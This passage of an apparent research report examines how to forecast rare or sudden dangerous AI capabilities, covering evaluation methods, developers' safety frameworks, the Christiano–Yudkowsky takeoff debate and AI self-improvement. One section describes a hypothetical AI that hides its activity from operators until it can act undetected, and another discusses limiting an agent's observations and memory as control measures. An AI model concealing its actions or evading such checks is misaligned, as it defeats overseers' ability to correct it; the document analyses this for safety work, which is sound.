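Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict these failures from small tests. For each request, they measured the probability that the model would respond with a particular harmful output. They then looked at how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory suggests that each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by about the same factor, where *p* is the probability for the riskiest request:

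| Requests | Highest probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 3.9 |

In this invented example, the evaluator measures the first two rows and calculates each later row by multiplying the previous row's −ln *p* by 0.75. Jones and colleagues fitted such a line to the ten riskiest requests in each test.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

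These forecasts do not cover the next model, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of request as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the requests change, and attackers have good reason to change them. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

### Predicting a skill before any model shows it

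To forecast an ability in a future model, a developer needs some sign of it in current models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found such a sign by fine-tuning weaker models, which means training them directly on the task. A model that does no better than chance when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning on thousands. Fine-tuning on more examples allows even weaker models to acquire the skill.

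Researchers fine-tuned early versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. For each amount, they found the pretraining loss at which scores on a test of a skill began to rise. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to forecast when models would acquire the skill without fine-tuning. They checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

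The forecasts worked on four tests, but only a short way ahead. For MMLU, they succeeded with models that had used 4.3 times less compute than the earliest model with the skill. The figures were 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 nats, the usual unit of loss, of the true value. For one large model family, Snell and colleagues equated a fall of 0.15 nats with growth from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could mean misjudging the necessary model size by a factor of almost three.

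The LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming test. The forecast was that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No one could check this because Meta had not trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

Forecasting an ability is much easier once it is visible. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models that used a thousandth of the compute, but only where the smaller models already performed above chance. Their own method also needs training examples of the ability, and a developer may not have examples of a dangerous plan. The method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

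Other forecasts rely on correlations between tests. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes simpler proxy tasks on which small models already differ, and on which success correlates with later success at the harder task. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared six forecasting approaches on 38 past models. It then used release dates to predict a general rating, and that rating to predict scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. A forecast from release dates assumes that the trend will continue, so it can't warn of a break in it.

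### Splitting a plan into milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating an agent's chance of completing a long task from its chances of completing each part. Their milestone method divides the task into ordered stages, starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the pass rates.

Measuring small probabilities takes far fewer attempts when each stage of a plan is tested separately. If a plan has four equally hard stages, a one-in-a-million chance of completing all of them means a pass rate of about 3% at each stage, and a 90% chance means a pass rate of about 97%. With 100 attempts at each stage, or 400 in total, an evaluator will almost certainly see successes while the chance of completing the whole plan is still one in a million. Testing the whole plan at once would take three million attempts.

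The calculation depends on the assumption that every successful attempt passes through the same stages in the same order. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. They ran 100 attempts at each stage and 100 at each whole task, mostly with GPT-4o. When success required the agent to get every stage right in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When they judged only the final answer, it fell outside on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate.

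The agents had found routes that the milestones left out. A person can solve a crossword in many orders, and a programmer can often fix bugs in any order. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks for their strong natural order, so the error may be larger in real work. In a safety test, underestimating an agent is the more dangerous error, since the agent may look harmless only because the evaluator didn't think of its plan.

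Phuong and her colleagues also proposed a method for tasks that an agent can't complete even in stages. At each step, the agent suggests several actions, ordered by how likely it was to choose them, and a human expert picks the first useful one. If this is suggestion number *i*, the method records log<sub>2</sub>(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which is equivalent to a success probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) for that step.

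The formula gives a step a success probability of only 1/2 even when the agent's first suggestion is good. An agent that needs no help on a 20-step task therefore gets an estimated success probability of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the true success rates.

An agent's chance of completing a plan also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that keeps its progress with one that must start over. If each of four stages has a 1% pass rate and each agent gets 100 attempts at individual stages, the agent that starts over has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the plan. The agent that keeps its progress has a 1.8% chance, because its four successes don't have to be consecutive.

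Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a test in which two Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. Phuong and her colleagues had put the chance of completing the task in one run below one in 2,700. But the same forty failures can support very different claims about safety, depending on whether an agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata's team calculated, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent sent back to the start by every failure could make 185 attempts at individual stages before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, compared with ten for an agent that keeps its progress.

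Both figures are valid only if no hidden cause makes all the stages easy together. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding an approach that solves every stage and otherwise fails them all. Each stage then has a 10% pass rate, so the milestone method gives a one in 10,000 chance of success, but the true chance is 10%.

### How developers leave room for fast progress

If a model can improve a lot before the next test, the developer must react well before the level it fears. Suppose it wants to act before a long plan reaches a 10% success probability, and the failure rate per step may halve once or several times between tests. Each halving replaces the success probability with its square root, so the alarm level is the square of 10% for one halving, the fourth power for two and the eighth power for three:

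| Halvings before the next test | Alarm level | Attempts at the whole plan | Attempts at each of four equal stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 300 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 300 |

The last two columns show how many attempts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing a success. Testing more often saves far more effort than sampling more heavily. The stages help just as much, provided every route goes through them.

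Developers' early safety policies set the intervals between tests by compute and time. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Snell and colleagues' forecasts reached 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in compute, so they would have covered one such interval at best. DeepMind's 2025 version added alert thresholds, meant to show that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next tests.

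METR's template for developers' safety policies includes a similar margin by setting pre-hazard thresholds below the dangerous ones. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses benchmarks of general skill as leading indicators. The best models must typically score below 70% on such a benchmark, so that scores still have room to rise as models improve.

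A margin must also cover improvements that need no new model, such as better prompts and tools. Guidelines from METR (2024) recommend that evaluators make a basic effort to get good performance from a model, then distinguish the remaining failures that a little more work would probably fix from those that reflect a real lack of ability. This gives an estimate of what users might soon achieve, but it depends on the evaluators' judgment of what is easy to fix.

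A developer can also apply the safeguards for a dangerous level before it is sure a model has reached that level. OpenAI did this with cybersecurity. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, a model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

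As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026, according to the model's system card. It was the first launch OpenAI had treated this way. On 7 August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as Critical on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later.

A steady climb in ability can pass two thresholds in seven months, so the 208 days between the two classifications don't show that ability jumped. Each classification means that a model has passed a threshold, or may have. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index rises by about 8 points in 208 days, enough to take a score from 22% to 78% on the FrontierMath curve described earlier. Quarterly tests would have given the company two checks between the classifications.

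The High label worked fairly well as a warning, because it gave OpenAI seven months to prepare for the next level. The specific warning about Astra came when the model already existed, only 25 days before the Critical label. That was early enough to limit who could use the model after release, but too late to protect against anything it might have done inside the company during training, the period Cohen's test covers.

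Committing to act on a warning is separate from running the tests that might give one. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

### Restricting what a language model can observe

Cohen's agent starts with no information about the world, so a limit on its observations limits everything it can learn about it. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet before anyone gives it a task. At 3 bits per token, a trillion tokens of pretraining text provide up to three trillion bits, while twenty bits are enough for Cohen's leap. A limit imposed after pretraining affects only what the model learns from then on.

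The |*O*| bound also starts from whatever success probability the model already has. If pretraining has given a model a 20% chance of completing a plan, the bound allows three yes-or-no answers to raise that chance to 100%.

Tools make the limit even harder to maintain. If there are about 100,000 possible tokens, a tool that returns just one allows an 11% chance of the leap from one in a million to 90%. With two tokens, the bound excludes nothing. An operator could replace every tool's output with "yes" or "no", but few customers would want an agent that can't read a web page, a file or an ordinary error message.

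A narrower, more practical restriction is to withhold only passwords, network plans and similar secrets, and let the agent read everything else, since signals unrelated to a secret don't help the agent guess it. Withholding them hinders plans that depend on a particular secret. It does much less against plans that rely on general skill, such as finding flaws in widely used software, because the agent may have learned that skill in pretraining or may work out what it lacks by thinking.

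Operators can also restrict what an agent keeps. In the four-stage example of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' model, making the agent start over after every failure reduces its chance of finishing within 100 attempts from 1.8% to about one in a million, even though it sees just as much during each attempt. Operators would have to wipe the agent's notes and files, undo its changes to other systems, and prevent it from leaving messages for its next attempt. As with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses, giving the agent its memory back would remove the protection.

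## The history of technology and the dispute over takeoff speed

How early a developer's alarm must go off depends on how often progress jumps ahead of its trend. AI's history is too short to show how often this happens, so researchers have looked for such jumps in older technologies, from ships and bridges to explosives, and found some very large ones. Whether AI will produce one is part of a long dispute about *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly and abruptly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

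### Ten large leaps

The most detailed search is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which this research group expanded until 2020. It covers 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers worked out how many years early it arrived. If a record rises from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>2</sub> in *t* years, and had previously been rising by *r* a year, the size of the *discontinuity* in years is

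$$\frac{x_2 - x_1}{r} - t$$

Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. At that rate it would have taken 100 years to reach 800, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early. For trends that grow by a steady percentage, the same calculation uses logarithms.

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities equivalent to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, of which 39 were equivalent to at least a hundred years. Many were in trends too patchy to predict. Only 14 were both large and clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic superconductor.

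Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a leap. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across. Then Alcock and Brown flew over in about 16 hours, four times as fast as the record liner. Their flight put the speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend. But aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that liners reached around 1909. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Sixteen years of gains in speed therefore showed up in the transatlantic record all at once, when aeroplanes had the range to cross.

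For missiles, physics makes the leap even larger. A ballistic missile flies unpowered most of the way, like a thrown stone, so it can only go far if it goes fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers a distance *d* at an average ground speed of

$$v = \sqrt{gd/2}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this comes to about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane to cross the Atlantic in 1945 averaged 288. So the first missile that could cross the ocean at all was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, and the Soviet R-7 of 1957 did so by about 500 years. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds climbing could have forecast this.

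Nuclear weapons were another kind of leap. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT per unit of weight to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a further increase of about eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of two doublings per thousand years, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller calculation gives about 7,000. The physics was new, the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power, so there may have been no leap in explosive power per dollar.

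The size of a discontinuity also depends on which curve the analyst draws through the past. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing by a steady percentage, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that headed for infinity in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early. (Nobody needed such a ship. It lost money for years, and its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable.)

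### What this implies for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends in AI Impacts (2019), or 32%, had at least one large, clear discontinuity. This share overstates the rate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one. They followed no formal procedure for choosing cases and warned that their selection was heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of these, or 8% of the 50, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

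A forecast for AI based on such shares depends on whether discontinuities come with the passing of time or with the number of attempts, and the data aren't enough to tell which. AI Impacts reports that large, clear discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, which gives about a 1% chance per decade. It also reports, from the same history, that they made up 1.4% of new data points. If an AI benchmark got a new record every three months, it would have 40 in a decade, and at 1.4% each the chance of at least one such discontinuity would be 43%.

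Measuring discontinuities in years of earlier progress causes a bigger problem. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity only if it is worth at least ten years of that progress, which is a very long time in AI. If time horizons double every four months, a ten-year discontinuity means 30 doublings at once, which would take the horizon from one hour to about a billion hours between one model and the next. On the FrontierMath curve described earlier, the leap that would defeat Cohen's test, from one in a million to 90%, is worth a little over three and a half years of progress on the Epoch index. AI Impacts therefore wouldn't count it, even if a model made the whole leap in a single release.

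AI Impacts found no discontinuity in its two AI trends, but for the same reason this is only mildly reassuring. The first trend, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, was so smooth that a point four years ahead of it stands out. The second, error rates in an image-recognition contest, covered only two years before AlexNet, the neural network that transformed the field.

The kind of trend mattered a good deal. AI Impacts distinguished *features*, which are desirable but not a technology's main purpose, from measures of performance, which track how well the technology serves that purpose. The size of a ship is a feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

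| Kind of trend | Trends examined | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

(These include discontinuities in unclear trends.) Six trends is a small sample, and zero out of six is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. But the pattern makes sense, because when many people work hard on the same measure, they find small improvements as they become available, whereas a measure nobody cares about can stay flat for decades and then jump when someone has a reason to improve it. A company's main benchmarks resemble the performance trends, while a dangerous skill that no one is training or testing for is more like a feature.

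Leaps also tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. Growth changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, testers who see a leap should shorten the interval before the next test, because fast progress will probably continue. Grace calls the link between leaps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking.

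### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument for gradual change is Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At present it doubles about every 25 years. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. On this view, there will be plenty of warning, though perhaps only a few years of it.

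Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing for an abrupt takeoff since at least 2008, went through the essay point by point in September 2021 and then debated Christiano directly. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it will have nearly the same effects. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but it was useless. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. He argues that someone looking back will always find a quantity that rose smoothly, but it may not be one that anybody was watching or cared about.

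One of his examples bears on Cohen's test. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because the other 5% would give it away. Once it can hide everything, it acts, so its behaviour changes suddenly even though its ability to hide grew gradually. The myopia and enormous reward that Cohen proposes are meant to prevent this by making it worthwhile for the agent to act while it would still be caught, but nobody plans to build the most capable commercial systems that way.

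Much of the argument was about chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery as humans but far less effect on the world. In his 2022 essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimp and again from chimp to human, but only the second step led to spaceships. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

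Christiano answered that evolution wasn't optimising for the ability to do science. A measure that nothing is optimising can stay flat and then rise sharply once something does. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it remembers to hire a sales department. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, which would prevent a similar jump.

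AI Impacts' table fits Christiano's answer, though it covers only six trends. Training experiments show a limit to that answer. In the Manufactoria runs, the developers optimised the measure they cared about, the share of puzzles fully solved, and it still rose abruptly after a long plateau. Working hard to improve a measure produces smooth progress only if partial improvements are achievable and raise the score. An industry is more likely than a single training run to find these intermediate steps, because thousands of people are trying different things. Christiano's view is therefore more plausible for AI in general than for any one skill.

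Yudkowsky replied that the chimp comparison still shows something about what is possible. Evolution selected people for chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. If one small set of changes can do that, AI developers might stumble on an equivalent before their narrower systems change the economy. This shows that such a step may exist, but it gives no reason to think developers will reach it before the narrower systems matter. Yudkowsky also expected regulations to keep those systems off the market. That would keep progress out of economic statistics, but researchers could still measure it in a laboratory.

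### Smooth trends and unknown thresholds

Alexander recounts the online discussion of the debate, in which Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of predicting text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have predicted from that trend when a model would become useful for anything. Christiano offered to make gradual predictions about whatever Yudkowsky considered important, whether jobs, revenue or benchmarks, and complained that Yudkowsky wouldn't name a measure.

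Both of them have a point, and the missile shows why. Rocket speeds were rising steadily, and anyone could calculate the speed a rocket needed to cross the Atlantic, so the leap was predictable. Language models also follow a steady trend, but the threshold for an ability is usually unknown until a model has crossed it. Du and his co-authors trained models on both sides of one such threshold, and so found the loss at which their models began to beat chance on exam questions. For an ability that no model has yet, we can infer from a smooth trend that the threshold is getting closer, but little about how far away it is.

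The debaters struggled to find anything to bet on because they expected much the same world until shortly before the end. They finally chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 and took Yudkowsky's figure to be 16%. He wrote that if this happened, he would raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%.

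It happened. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes how both companies reached the standard in July 2025, and a comment under Christiano's post says that he confirmed the result. By his scoring, Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit, since he had given the outcome twice the probability. (Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is only slightly more than 84%.)

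One bit is weak evidence, and this one is only loosely related to the question. Christiano had said in advance that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in areas where many people compete, because few had worked on proving theorems and there was almost no trend to extend. AI reached gold sooner than either man thought likely, but there was still a public intermediate step, since Google DeepMind had announced a silver-medal performance in July 2024, a year earlier.

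### A smooth takeoff can be very fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by duration. According to AI Impacts, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be moderate or faster on this scale, though people often use the term to mean a comfortable one.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI can replace human workers completely and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the economy grows like this:

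| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would bring it past double. It then doubles again in the fifth year. This just meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, and AI grows at the same rate throughout. But someone reading the growth figures would see nothing remarkable until the second year, three years before the economy doubles in a single year.

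Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski safely. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

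To predict whether tests will catch a continuous takeoff, we need to know its speed and the interval between tests. Capability can rise continuously and still cross the whole dangerous range between two tests if it rises fast enough, while a discontinuous jump does no harm if it is small.

### AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky expected an abrupt takeoff mainly because he thought AI would start to improve itself. Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback doesn't work so smoothly, and gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones but grows without limit if each leads to 1.001.

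The difference eventually becomes enormous, but only after many generations. Starting from one neutron, the reaction that dies out produces about 630 neutrons in its first 1,000 generations, and the growing one produces about 1,700. After 10,000 generations, the totals are about 1,000 and 22 million. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons per generation takes nearly 700 generations to double. In a bomb, a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation were a new AI model and took three months, one doubling would take more than 170 years. Crossing the threshold starts runaway growth, but its speed depends on how far the factor is above one and how long each generation takes.

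Alexander doubted that AI has a threshold like this at all, because knowledge doesn't decay as neutrons disappear. He imagined a person who can edit his own brain and finds one improvement after a year. The next might take longer, because he found the easiest one first, or less time, because he is now smarter. The whole question is which effect is stronger. Suppose AI ability, on whatever scale suits, takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage more or less time than the one before:

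| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 4.5 years | 49 days |
| The same | 10 years | 1 year |
| 25% longer | 33 years | 7.5 years |

In the top row, progress is smooth, and each doubling is like the last but takes less time. Testing once a quarter is ample at first but useless by the end, because ability rises by about 17% in the first three months and more than eightfold from July through September of the fifth year. If the pattern continued, ability would double infinitely many times within five years, so something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop it.

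So a feedback loop can turn gradual progress into jumps between tests without any sudden discovery. Whether AI research fits the top row or the bottom one is an empirical question. Limits on how fast a system can learn from the real world could slow the loop.

### How much can a mind learn from a webcam?

Cohen wanted to slow an agent's learning by restricting its observations. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that this would do little against a sufficiently intelligent agent. In his story *That Alien Message*, humanity receives a message from another world at one bit per second, and a single bit is the smallest observation space that can carry information. After five hours, people notice that the message roughly repeats every 16,384 bits. They divide it into groups of 32 bits and find that each group resembles both its neighbour and the group 512 places later, as the points in a picture would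 if each row were 512 points wide. They then see that the picture changes less in one direction than in the other, which an ordinary flat picture shouldn't do, and start to work out what kind of world it shows.

According to a summary in a LessWrong rerun of the story, the moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible. A huge team going over such a message bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames. Yudkowsky went further, writing that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

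In 2023, the blogger titotal took up this passage and disputed it. The trouble is that the frames contain almost nothing that favours Einstein. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, so their predictions for the apple differ by about a tenth of the width of an atom. No webcam can detect that. Bayes' rule gives

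$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{frames} \mid \text{Einstein})}{P(\text{frames} \mid \text{Newton})}$$

and here the fraction is practically 1. Whatever odds the superintelligence gave Einstein's theory before it saw the apple, it gives the same odds afterwards. Those odds would be low, since Newton's law of gravity is much shorter to write down and easier to compute, and a programmer simulating an apple in a room would never choose Einstein's equations.

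Yudkowsky's claim is still consistent with this, because he said only that the theory would be under consideration. But the webcam then contributes little, since a mind that lists every possible law of physics in order of simplicity will eventually reach general relativity without any observations. Such a brute-force search is far beyond any computer. If a theory takes 100 bits to write down, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> candidates of that length, and a machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 40,000 years. A real reasoner has to use what it already knows to narrow the search.

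A reader of the original story made the related objection that a video of a falling rock wouldn't reveal human psychology to an AI, however intelligent, because the same rock could fall on any number of alien planets. The video has nothing to do with the question, and counting the signals an AI receives doesn't measure their relevance, just as it doesn't show that a camera is pointed at a blank wall. Another reader pointed out that the people in the story, like Einstein, had spent their lives in a world full of things to learn from before they looked at the first bit.

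As in the story, a narrow channel doesn't keep an agent ignorant for long. Cohen's leap requires twenty yes-or-no answers, which an agent can receive in twenty seconds at one bit per second. The answers help only if they bear on the agent's plan and it already knows enough to use them. An agent that starts with no knowledge won't know enough for a long time, but a language model usually does before anyone gives it a task.

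### Experiments take time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that the outside world limits how fast AI applications can improve. A chess program can play millions of games against itself at almost no risk, but a self-driving car has to gather experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so its developers can extend its use only step by step. Medicines need trials, and organisations take years to change how they work. A more intelligent system can learn more from each trial, but it still has to wait for patients to respond to the treatment.

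The usual answer is that AI research is an exception. Its experiments are programs, and the results come back to the same computers within hours or days. An AI that writes better training code doesn't have to wait for changes to roads or hospitals. If AI can speed up its own improvement anywhere, it should do so first in AI research, and the resulting systems might then find ways around the delays in other fields.

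Yet computer experiments take time too. If waiting for results makes up a share *w* of a research project, and AI does everything else *s* times as fast, the project as a whole speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

With *w* at 30% and *s* at 10, that is a factor of 2.7, and even an infinite *s* would raise it only to 3.3. Yudkowsky once asked whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. If thinking were all the work, they would need 47 seconds. If just 1% of the year and a half went on building and testing, they would need at least five days. That would still be a hundredfold acceleration, so a takeoff slowed by this kind of bottleneck could still be fast.

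The size of *w* in AI research isn't fixed. Sun and colleagues' runs on factory puzzles took days, and faster thinking would not have shortened them on the same processors. But an AI could choose smaller experiments, stop hopeless ones early, or write code that runs faster. It could also learn more from each experiment. A training run produces far more data than a person can read, so computing power and time are what limit researchers, and a cap on the number of signals would barely affect them.

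There is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but so far it doesn't show a runaway loop. OpenAI estimates that agents already complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If they took over 46% of all research work and did it instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.9 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because agents do worse on longer tasks and people have to check their work.

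METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have been rising almost twice as fast as before. This estimate measures results instead of tasks, and it is the strongest sign of acceleration, though an uncertain one. Part of the gain may also come from more computing power or more staff. A one-time increase in speed would fit every row of the table of doublings. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require doubling times that keep shrinking while staff and computing power stay the same, and no company holds those constant.

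The public record points the other way for now. The best score on the Epoch index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to September 2026, while AI went from helping with code to doing a good part of the research. If each advance had been making the next one much quicker, the line should have curved upwards, unless the problems were getting harder at about the same rate. Unreleased models may already have departed from that trend, and outsiders will find out only when companies release them or give a group like METR access.
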